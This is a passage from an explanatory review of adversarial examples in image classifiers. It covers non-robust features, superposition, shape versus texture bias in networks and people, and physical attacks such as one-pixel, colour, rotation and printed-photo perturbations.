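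The original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), accept much of this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They give the example of a network that labels green pictures "frog", including one of a horse on grass. A new network can learn from that mistake that green suggests a frog, which is often correct. They add that their experiment also worked when the new network had a different design, so it could not have copied the first network's weights. The new network must therefore have learned features from the first, and these can only help it on ordinary photographs if they are useful there. I think this answer succeeds, but the researchers also concede that a network's wrong answers can teach useful features with no attack involved.

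### Perturbations that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran's objection is more direct. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. The attack lowers the sum of two losses:

loss of the target network for the new label + average loss of ten other networks for the correct label.

The change must therefore make the target network label a dog "frog" while the ten other networks still label it "dog". Nakkiran then tested the resulting images on newly trained networks not used in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment with each class shifted to the next.

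| Attack | Gets the new label from the target | Gets the new label from a fresh network | After training on the altered set: correct label | After training on the altered set: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

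With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned the visible animals and almost nothing that helped it give correct labels. Whatever had fooled the target network was specific to that network. The perturbations may still strengthen patterns typical of dogs, since the attack also lowers the other networks' loss for "dog". But they lack useful features for "frog", which shows that a network can be fooled without such features.

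The table also complicates the claim that networks rely more on faint patterns than on visible ones, because this seems to depend on the attack and its budget. With ordinary L∞ attacks, Nakkiran's new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so the visible animals influenced it more than the perturbations did. In the original L2 experiment, the perturbations had more influence.

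Nakkiran also devised a task in which no faint pattern predicts the label. Each picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier can resist L∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on nearly all test pictures. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the training set. Overfitting to wrong labels had created the weakness, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with half-black pictures.

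Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing overfitting and other faults in networks will not eliminate adversarial examples, because some come from patterns that improve accuracy. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from such patterns. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that narrower claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features.

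### What kind of patterns are they?

A pattern that helps predict the label "frog" may still have little to do with frogs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) contrasts two possibilities. The pattern could be an artefact of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise. Or it could be a small part of something recognisable, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that predicts the label well but takes only a small change to imitate. The paper favours the second for many non-robust features. If it is right, a perturbation can look like noise even though the classifier learned its response from real noses and whiskers.

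*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary training with labels. The methods it tries include contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features extracted from networks trained with labels worked poorly with these methods, and the paper describes the features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

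This limits the claim by Ilyas and colleagues without contradicting it. They define usefulness only in terms of predicting the label, and a pattern can do that without helping to reconstruct a picture. But it is a reason to be careful with the phrase "features of the data", because the patterns are in the photographs but their value comes from the task of predicting labels.

### Why the same example fools different networks

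Testing whether a perturbation transfers to a separately trained network is a good way to test these explanations. The second network has different weights, so we would expect a perturbation that exploited only an accident of the first network's weights to fail on it. Nakkiran's perturbations do fail, but ordinary ones often succeed, as Papernot and colleagues showed by attacking commercial classifiers.

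Overfitting could explain some transfer between networks trained on the same pictures, since they might fit the same noise. It doesn't explain transfer well when the training sets were drawn independently, and Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier findings of transfer between such networks. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains why errors may lie close to a picture, but not why two classifiers make the same error in the same place. Goodfellow and colleagues' account requires the networks to have learned similar weights. Useful features would explain the similarity, because networks trained on the same kind of photographs can all lower their loss by learning them.

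The useful-feature account also predicts that a network design that readily learns the features in a perturbation will be easier to fool with it. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the shifted-label pictures made with the ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of each design. Designs that learned more from the shifted-label pictures were fooled more often, even when the researchers counted only cases where the network gave the attacker's chosen label.

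Five designs are a small sample, and some may be better at learning everything. Nakkiran's examples provide stronger evidence because he designed them not to transfer between models and found that models trained on them no longer learned useful features. Engstrom and colleagues report that his training set falls on the same trend line as the five designs.

### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation is based on how a network stores features. Each layer computes a list of numbers, and many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other. A network can represent more than n features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

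Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, a vector of length 1. When a later layer reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the other features i.

Suppose the feature "round outline" has an overlap vᵢ · vⱼ of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. An ordinary picture might activate two of them at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading for roundness. A threshold of 0.25 can filter this out. But if an attacker raises all 50 features by 0.1 each, together they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network responds as if the picture contained a round outline. Small changes to many features add up here, just as the 10,000 small pixel changes did in the linear detector.

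Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, develop this idea from a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues. They trained small networks to compress 100 numbers into 20 and then rebuild them. If most of the numbers are usually zero, overlapping features are rarely active together, so the network can store features with more overlap. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often the numbers were zero. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

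They then reversed the experiment by training the small networks to resist attacks, and superposition fell. Some of these networks were more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so robustness may depend on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a network such as ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few features in a long learned list. Its reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. This measure is indirect, and the comparison tests only whether robustness reduces superposition, not whether superposition causes adversarial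 examples.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active features. A multi-step attack raised the count in ResNet18's last group of layers from 126 to 351, as expected from interference, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. They suggest that multi-step attacks exploit interference in the later layers more effectively.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the true label is known even after an attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Attacks on the network closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features in that layer. This is not surprising, since a linear network's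 gradient follows from the same weights.

With a wider layer that had as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class its own direction at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Adding classes without adding dimensions steadily reduced robust accuracy. The task contains no faint pattern that predicts the label, so the weakness must come from the way the network stores the classes.

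Stevinson and colleagues also derive the prediction that two networks have the same best attacks if their features have the same overlaps, even if one network's feature directions are a rotated version of the other's. They varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, which affects how a network arranges its features. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. With a pattern of correlation across all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

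For photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the scores. An attack that made a network label a truck as a "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps between the classes, then compared the predictions with the measured effects. On CIFAR10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional version labelled 58.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

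Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, but the overlaps predicted little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient to produce adversarial examples but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and that weakness may differ between networks.

Superposition and useful features can also work together. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment succeeds because perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. The accounts differ about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is more fragile the more a small change to the picture can reverse the pattern. For Stevinson and colleagues, fragility also depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in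 another.

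## Do classifiers and people recognise shapes in the same way?

For the most part, the networks that researchers have examined most closely do not recognise shapes the way people do. They tell circles from squares by small pieces of the outline, regardless of how the pieces are arranged, while people rely mainly on the arrangement. Newer networks depend less on fine detail, and some adversarial perturbations slightly influence people too, so the difference is smaller than the earliest results suggested.

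### A square made of curves

In *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker, Lu and colleagues turned a photograph classifier into a circle detector. They took AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, replaced its 1,000 labels with "circle" and "square", and retrained it on white outlines of many sizes in many positions. In one version, only the last set of weights could change, so the network had to use features it had learned from photographs. In the other, every weight could change. The first version mislabelled 1.7% of the outlines held back for testing, and the second mislabelled 1.0%.

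These low error rates don't show how the networks told circles from squares. The two shapes differ overall, but also in their parts, since a circle is curved everywhere and a square has straight sides and corners. The researchers therefore drew eight outlines whose parts conflicted with their overall shape, four squares made of half-circles and four circles made of small corners.

Both versions labelled all four squares "circle", with at least 96% confidence, and the two larger circles "square", with at least 99% confidence. They labelled only the two smaller circles as a person would, probably because the circles' corners were so small that the network's filters blurred them into a curve. VGG-19, a deeper network, gave the same eight labels.

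A simple detector shows how a classifier can identify a circle from local curves. Suppose it has eight features, each responding to a short arc that bulges in a different direction (up, up and right, right, and so on) anywhere in the picture. The "circle" score is the number of features that respond. A plain circle scores 8 and a plain square scores 0, so the detector makes no errors on ordinary outlines.

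A square built from half-circles that bulge outwards also scores 8. The bumps along the top contain arcs facing up, up and left, and up and right, and the other three sides supply the remaining directions. A circle cut into pieces and scattered across the picture still scores 8, but a circle made of corners scores 0. This detector fails because it ignores positions altogether, unlike the disc template, which fails because it depends on exact positions.

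Baker and colleagues then tried to make the overall shape the only useful clue. They drew circles and squares out of straight lines, squiggles, clouds and stars, and labelled each picture by its overall shape. Clouds now appeared in both classes, so finding one no longer helped. AlexNet learned the task almost perfectly, and its labels now matched the overall shape for six of the eight conflicting outlines, up from two. For VGG-19, the number rose from two to four.

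Further tests cast doubt on this improvement. The researchers took the four outlines whose labels had changed and broke them into disconnected fragments. AlexNet gave the fragments the same labels as the whole outlines, with about the same confidence. When they drew a circle made up of larger corners, the label went back to "square". The researchers concluded that the network had learned to rely on coarser filters, which smooth over small details and respond to longer stretches of the outline.

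They also drew circles and squares from short lines turned at random. The paper gives AlexNet's accuracy on these as 59.3%, but its counts suggest 51.5%, about what guessing would give. The network correctly labelled 1,350 of 1,369 circles but only 59 of 1,369 squares.

The paper has no human participants. It asserts that nobody would call the square made of curves a circle, which seems a safe assumption for these drawings. Its broader conclusion, that overall shape plays no role in how such networks recognise objects, is harder to accept because it is based on only three old networks and a handful of outlines. The networks also had only two labels to choose from, while a person could answer "a square made of curves".

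Other experiments by the same group do include people. According to *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, networks did nearly as well on scrambled silhouettes of objects as on intact ones, but very badly when the silhouettes kept their overall shape and gained jagged edges. People showed the opposite pattern. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, tested three other relations:

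- **Same or different.** Networks had to decide whether two outlines had the same shape. On new shapes, their accuracy was close to chance.
- **Inside or outside.** A dot lay either inside or outside a closed figure. With all its weights free to change, the network reached 74%, and about 66% on new kinds of figure.
- **More or fewer sides.** Networks learned to compare polygons with three to five sides, but fell to chance on polygons with six to ten.

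People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and applied them to new pictures without difficulty.

### Curve and circle units

Researchers have nevertheless found parts of networks that respond to curves and circles. A unit, or neuron, is one of the sums a layer computes, repeated at every position in the picture. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues propose in *Zoom In* that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between units. They mainly studied InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet.

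*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the early units into groups. Units in the first layers respond to simple edges and colours, and units in later ones respond to boundaries, curves, small circles, spirals and triangles. Some units detect small circles by combining curves. The evidence is strongest for the curve units. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of an artificial network by hand to do the same. Their handmade units responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations much as the trained ones did.

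A circle unit of this kind could work better than the counting detector above. Suppose it adds up the outputs of eight curve units placed around a small ring, each responding to an arc that bulges away from the centre. Scattered arcs don't activate it, because each arc has to be in the right place. But the arcs of a circle three times as large fall outside the ring, so the unit doesn't respond, while a person sees a circle at either size. And if six of the eight arcs are enough to activate the unit, it also responds to a letter C.

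When a unit responds to circles, we still need to know what else activates it, what range of sizes it responds to, and whether the final scores depend on it. AlexNet could have had circle units and still labelled the square made of curves "circle" if the final layer gave more weight to the curves than to those units.

Comparing whole layers also doesn't show whether AlexNet represents overall shape. Baker and colleagues measured how similar the network's internal values were for different outlines. In the second layer, the most similar pair was an ordinary circle and a circle made of corners, which might suggest that the layer represents overall shape. But when the researchers replaced the ordinary outlines with small ones away from the centre, the most similar pairs were those of the same size, whatever their shape.

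Later work has also revised the idea that one unit stands for one feature. InceptionV1 seemed to have no curve units for some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, the tool that Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition. Some of the features they found closely matched the known curve units, and others covered several of the missing orientations. The network had apparently represented those orientations as combinations of units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers. A search through single units can therefore miss a feature the network has.

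### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known comparison using photographs tests shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the surface pattern of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock.

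Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second (the paper gives both 200 and 300 milliseconds), followed by a patch of noise. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison with a network fairer. The participants then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and said there was no right or wrong answer.

When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither category, so they are not accuracy rates. In a separate experiment, people who were told to ignore the shape and pick the texture still showed a substantial preference for shape.

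One reason for the networks' preference is that local detail is often enough to classify ImageNet photographs, so learning outlines adds little. The researchers tested a modified ResNet-50 whose features each covered a patch of only 9 by 9 pixels. Its five highest-scoring labels included the correct one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network.

To remove this clue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, creating a dataset they called Stylized-ImageNet. The patch network now scored only 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures scored 79.0%. This ResNet-50 also chose the shape in 81% of the decisive answers on the conflicting pictures, up from 22%. It was more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, although blurring affected it more.

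A stronger preference for shape did not remove adversarial examples. The paper doesn't test them, but Geirhos said in The Register's *Object-recognition AI*, without giving figures, that a model trained on Stylized-ImageNet was still susceptible. Adding the repainted pictures to the training set does seem to help somewhat. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), a ResNet-50 trained on both the ordinary and the repainted pictures was more accurate under attack than one trained on the ordinary pictures alone.

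The tilted circle detector, which used both roundness and a faint pattern, shows why the weakness can remain. As long as a new texture doesn't contain that pattern, the detector will classify by shape every time, but an attacker can still change its label with a tiny perturbation. An attack can use any clue that affects the score, including the faint pattern, whereas pictures with conflicting cues only test which of two large, visible clues has more influence.

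A preference for shape did not carry over to outlines either. Baker and colleagues retrained one of the shape-preferring ResNet-50 networks on their circles and squares. It learned to classify the ordinary outlines with 97.5% accuracy, but then labelled nearly everything else "circle", including a rhombus and a rectangle with extra corners on its sides.

### Newer networks, and doubts about the test

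Two recent studies dispute the claim that networks prefer texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "textures" in the conflicting pictures often contain recognisable pieces of objects. The style-transfer program also spreads the texture over the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

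Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from photographs. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the patches to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the main edges. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the altered photographs into the same 16 categories. The table gives their accuracy as a share of their accuracy on the original photographs.

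| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

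The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing, so the researchers conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. This fits the circle and square experiments, where the networks relied on pieces of outline. With better training, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy after the finer shuffle, and CLIP came very close to people on all three tests.

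CLIP and people could get similar scores by different methods. The finer shuffle also destroys more of the overall arrangement and adds false edges where patches meet. Some modern training methods alter patches of the training pictures, so the networks may have improved partly because they had seen similar damage in training. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. All the networks in the table are small by current standards, with fewer than 90 million weights.

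The features a network relies on also depend on its task. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of images, the networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether the conflicting pictures were recognisable. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the textures in the pictures by Geirhos and colleagues was only 0.29. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet also did badly. When any of their labels could count as the answer, their top label matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so the texture preference comes from about a quarter of the answers.

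Shape preference is a ratio, so it also doesn't measure how often a network recognises shapes or textures. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape preference, 80%, as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

Kim and colleagues built a test with separate pictures of clear shapes, such as an hourglass, and clear textures, such as a brain coral. A network's score for each picture is 1 divided by the position of the correct label in its ranking, so second place scores a half. They average the scores for shapes and for textures separately, then calculate each average's share of their sum. The texture share for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. Six larger networks from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, trained on much larger collections of pictures, all had a significant bias towards shape.

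These numbers measure something slightly different from what Geirhos and colleagues measured. The new test measures how well a network recognises each kind of clue alone, and a network that recognises both equally well might still classify by texture when they conflict. I think the safest reading is that the old figure of 22% exaggerated how much the networks depended on texture, but that they did depend on local detail and have since come to depend on it less.

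The two tests also give different results for networks trained to resist attacks. On the older pictures, this training increased the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so, but on the new ones it had no significant effect. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also found a preference for shape in these networks, but most of their individual units were generalists that responded to simple, low-level features. Resistance to small changes is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises whole shapes as people do.

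*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines whether the internal values of transformers, a newer network design, distinguish an object from its background, a basic step in human vision. Most of the transformers tested could do this from shape, and in several of them random textures made no difference. The study found no sign that they used symmetry, and a direct comparison with people is still needed.

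### Can adversarial perturbations influence people?

If people and networks use some of the same features, a perturbation calculated to fool networks might also affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, under conditions that favoured the effect. They used perturbations that transferred strongly between networks, adapted the networks to imitate the first stages of human vision, and limited the time people had. Under these conditions, the perturbations influenced people's answers.

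All seven of these researchers also worked on *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which allowed longer viewing. It reports that subtle perturbations still influenced people, so the effect does not depend entirely on a brief glimpse.

Influencing people's choices is a much weaker effect than causing the errors in the earlier sections. Suppose we show people a slightly altered circle and ask whether it looks more like a square or a triangle, though it is neither. Without any influence, about 50% would choose "square". If a perturbation aimed at "square" raises this to 55%, it has influenced their choices, even though everyone may still see a circle. With 100 answers, 55% could easily be due to chance, since the typical random variation is 5 percentage points. With 10,000 answers, that variation falls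 to 0.5 points, so the same 55% would be overwhelming evidence of a small effect.

We can estimate how such an effect would change an easier decision. We model a person's impression as a number that varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the person answers "square" when the number is above zero. To raise the share of "square" answers from 50% to 55%, the perturbation must shift the average by 0.126. If the choice is between "circle" and "square", and the average impression of a clear circle is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, the same shift raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.20%, less than one extra mistake in 1,000.

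Brief viewing makes a small influence easier to detect because it makes people less certain. If a glimpse triples the random variation in this example, the same shift raises the error rate from 15.9% to 16.9%, or one extra mistake in 100. By contrast, GoogLeNet had no time limit and still labelled the altered panda "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

Any visible change can make a picture harder to recognise, so an experiment must also test whether the perturbation's specific pattern influences people's answers. One control is to add the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its size the same but stops its pattern from lining up with the picture. Another is to offer two wrong answers, as in the square and triangle question, and check whether people favour the one the attacker chose, since merely making the picture harder to recognise would not lead them to favour either.

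The choice of answers also matters in studies where people guess the label a network gave to an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could do this reliably for patterns, television-like static, handwritten digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects. But people can guess a network's label without making the same mistake. The evolved "baseball" picture described earlier has red stitching on white, so someone choosing between "baseball" and "starfish" can easily pick the network's label without seeing a ball.

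*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested this objection in five experiments that varied the selection of images, the answer choices, the method of attack and the network's training dataset. Once the experiments controlled for all of these, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom chose it, especially if the other answers also shared superficial features with the image, such as colour.

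## Which visible changes and real objects fool classifiers?

Classifiers can mislabel a picture after a visible change that people would consider irrelevant to the label, such as a new colour, a slight turn, a sticker or a written word. Many of these changes are far larger than the pixel budgets in the earlier sections. Some also work on printed pictures and solid objects in front of a camera.

Suppose nearly all the circles in a detector's training pictures happened to be red, so it learned to score shapes as roundness + 2 × redness, where each clue is worth +1 or −1. A red circle scores 3, but a blue circle scores −1, so the detector misses it. A person sees that the colour has changed and still answers "circle". An attacker can cause this error by changing the colour, without calculating a gradient.

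Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, define such errors without a norm. If h(x) is the label a person gives to a picture and f(x) is the classifier's label, the altered picture x′ must satisfy

h(x′) = h(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

No program can calculate h, so researchers choose a kind of change that people usually ignore and search the changed pictures for errors. The results depend heavily on how many versions of each picture they try. If a classifier mislabels only 3 in every 1,000 versions of a picture, 1,000 independent tries will find at least one error 95% of the time.

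### One pixel

The smallest visible change is a single pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) tested three networks on CIFAR10 photographs that the networks had labelled correctly. Changing one pixel altered the label of 22.6%, 35.2% or 31.4% of the photographs, depending on the network. The better-known figures of 64% to 73% come from a test on another version of the test set, published on the competition site Kaggle. That version contains rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and the test included pictures the networks had already mislabelled.

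CIFAR10 photographs have only 1,024 pixels, while AlexNet's pictures have 51,529. Against AlexNet, the attack succeeded on 16% of 150 ImageNet photographs, and the average confidence in the wrong label was 23%. AlexNet was easy to fool because it labels only 57% of unaltered photographs correctly.

The change is small only in the number of pixels. In the Kaggle and ImageNet tests, the chosen pixel's brightness changed by an average of 123 to 158 steps out of 255 in each colour. That is an L2 distance of at least 0.8, more than the limit of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR10.

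Su and colleagues suggest that adding up many small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues described, may not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive. In the linear circle detector with equal weights, an attacker had to change at least 100 pixels. If a network changes its answer when one pixel changes, either it responds to that pixel much more strongly than to most others or the picture was already close to the decision boundary. But at least 65% of the original CIFAR10 pictures kept their labels after the one-pixel attack, so this applies to only a minority of them.

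*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies published since then. Most used small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR10, and only two came with complete code. The reviewers found almost no standardised measurements for vision transformers or for the image half of models such as CLIP, and they warn that this gap is not evidence that newer designs resist the attack. They claim in the abstract that one pixel can "reliably" cause confident errors, but the results on the original CIFAR10 pictures don't support a claim that strong.

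A one-pixel attack also requires access to the digital file. A spot of paint on an object rarely fills exactly one pixel of a photograph, and the pixel it fills changes whenever the camera moves.

### Colour and position

Hosseini and Poovendran changed the colours in images without changing the pattern of brightness. They described each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). Their program shifted every pixel's hue by one random amount and its saturation by another, and kept the value fixed. A circle detector that used only the value would give every recoloured version of a picture the same score. Yet the pixels can change greatly. Moving a pure red pixel halfway round the wheel turns it cyan, which changes all three of its colour numbers by the full range.

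A VGG16 network labelled 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR10 test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 5.7% when a program could try up to 1,000 colour shifts on each photograph, stopping at the first that made the network mislabel it. A single shift of hue was enough to fool the network on more than 14% of the photographs. That 14% is closer to the effect of a random colour change, because the 5.7% accuracy came from repeated tries.

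The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes did hardly better, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 trained on recoloured pictures kept 69.1% accuracy. People can recognise CIFAR10's classes without relying on colour, because these are animals and vehicles that come in many colours or have distinctive shapes, though they would use colour to tell a lemon from a lime.

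Rotating and shifting a picture can also fool a classifier. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. They tried 775 combinations for each picture and counted the network as correct only if it labeled every version correctly.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy in the worst of 775 positions |
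|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

Rotating a centred disc does not change the image, so the disc template from earlier still detects it. Moving the disc by 10 of the 100 pixels lowers its score from 1 to 0.58, below the threshold of 0.7, so the template misses it. The table shows how much position still affects convolutional networks.

A search over pixels can follow the gradient of the loss, but this often fails for rotations because the loss rises and falls many times as the picture turns, and the program gets stuck on a low peak. Trying many positions finds more errors and does not require the network's weights. As with colour, resistance to small pixel changes did not carry over to rotations, and combining the two kinds of change lowered accuracy further.

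### Printed pictures

Everything so far assumes that the attacker controls the file the classifier reads. Printing a picture and photographing it should weaken a pixel-level change, because this blurs neighbouring pixels together and alters their colours.

Blurring can weaken the attack on the linear circle detector, in which changing every pixel by 0.01 raised the score from −0.5 to +0.5. If the signs of the detector's weights are random and the camera replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average, brightened and darkened pixels within each block partly cancel, and on average only a quarter of the effect survives. If the blur doesn't change the original picture's score, the altered picture scores −0.25 and keeps the label "not a circle". But if the four weights in every block had the same sign, the attacker would change all four pixels equally and averaging would remove none of the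 effect, so coarse patterns should survive a camera better than fine ones.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested this with an office printer and a phone. They used the weights of the Inception v3 network to alter ImageNet photographs to fool it. They then printed the altered photographs and photographed the pages in normal indoor light, with the phone pointing roughly straight at the paper. A program straightened and cropped each picture. The table gives the share of correct labels for four of their settings, each with 102 randomly chosen photographs. The budget is in brightness steps out of 255. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing.

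| Attack and budget | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, original file | Altered, photographed | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| One step, 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label, 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label, 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

The many-step attack was far stronger on the original files but far weaker once the images were photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to its subtler perturbations. With about 100 pictures per setting, chance can easily move a percentage by five points, so the bottom row is not evidence that the attack still had any effect on the photographs.

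The many-step attack still failed on most photographs when the researchers kept only pictures that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. At the budget of 16, the network labelled 87.5% of the photographed versions correctly, compared with 5.1% for the one-step attack. High confidence from many small steps apparently depends on finely matched pixel values that a camera destroys. In separate tests on the files, changing brightness or contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those made with many steps.

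### A turtle labelled "rifle"

An attacker can plan for the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for a pattern that works on average over many possible photographs. Their program draws a random transformation t, which might turn the object, move it, change the lighting or add camera noise. It then adjusts the altered pattern x′ to maximise

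average of log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × average distance between t(x′) and t(x).

The first term rewards patterns that produce the chosen label across the transformations. The second penalizes visible changes, with weight λ.

Averaging a pattern's effect over several views can help a program find one that works from all of them. Suppose pattern A raises the wrong label's score by 3 from the front but lowers it by 2 from the side, while pattern B raises it by 1 from both directions. A program that considers only the front view picks A, but one that averages the two views picks B, because B's average is 1 and A's is 0.5. If a rise of 1 is enough to change the label, B changes it from both directions and A only from the front.

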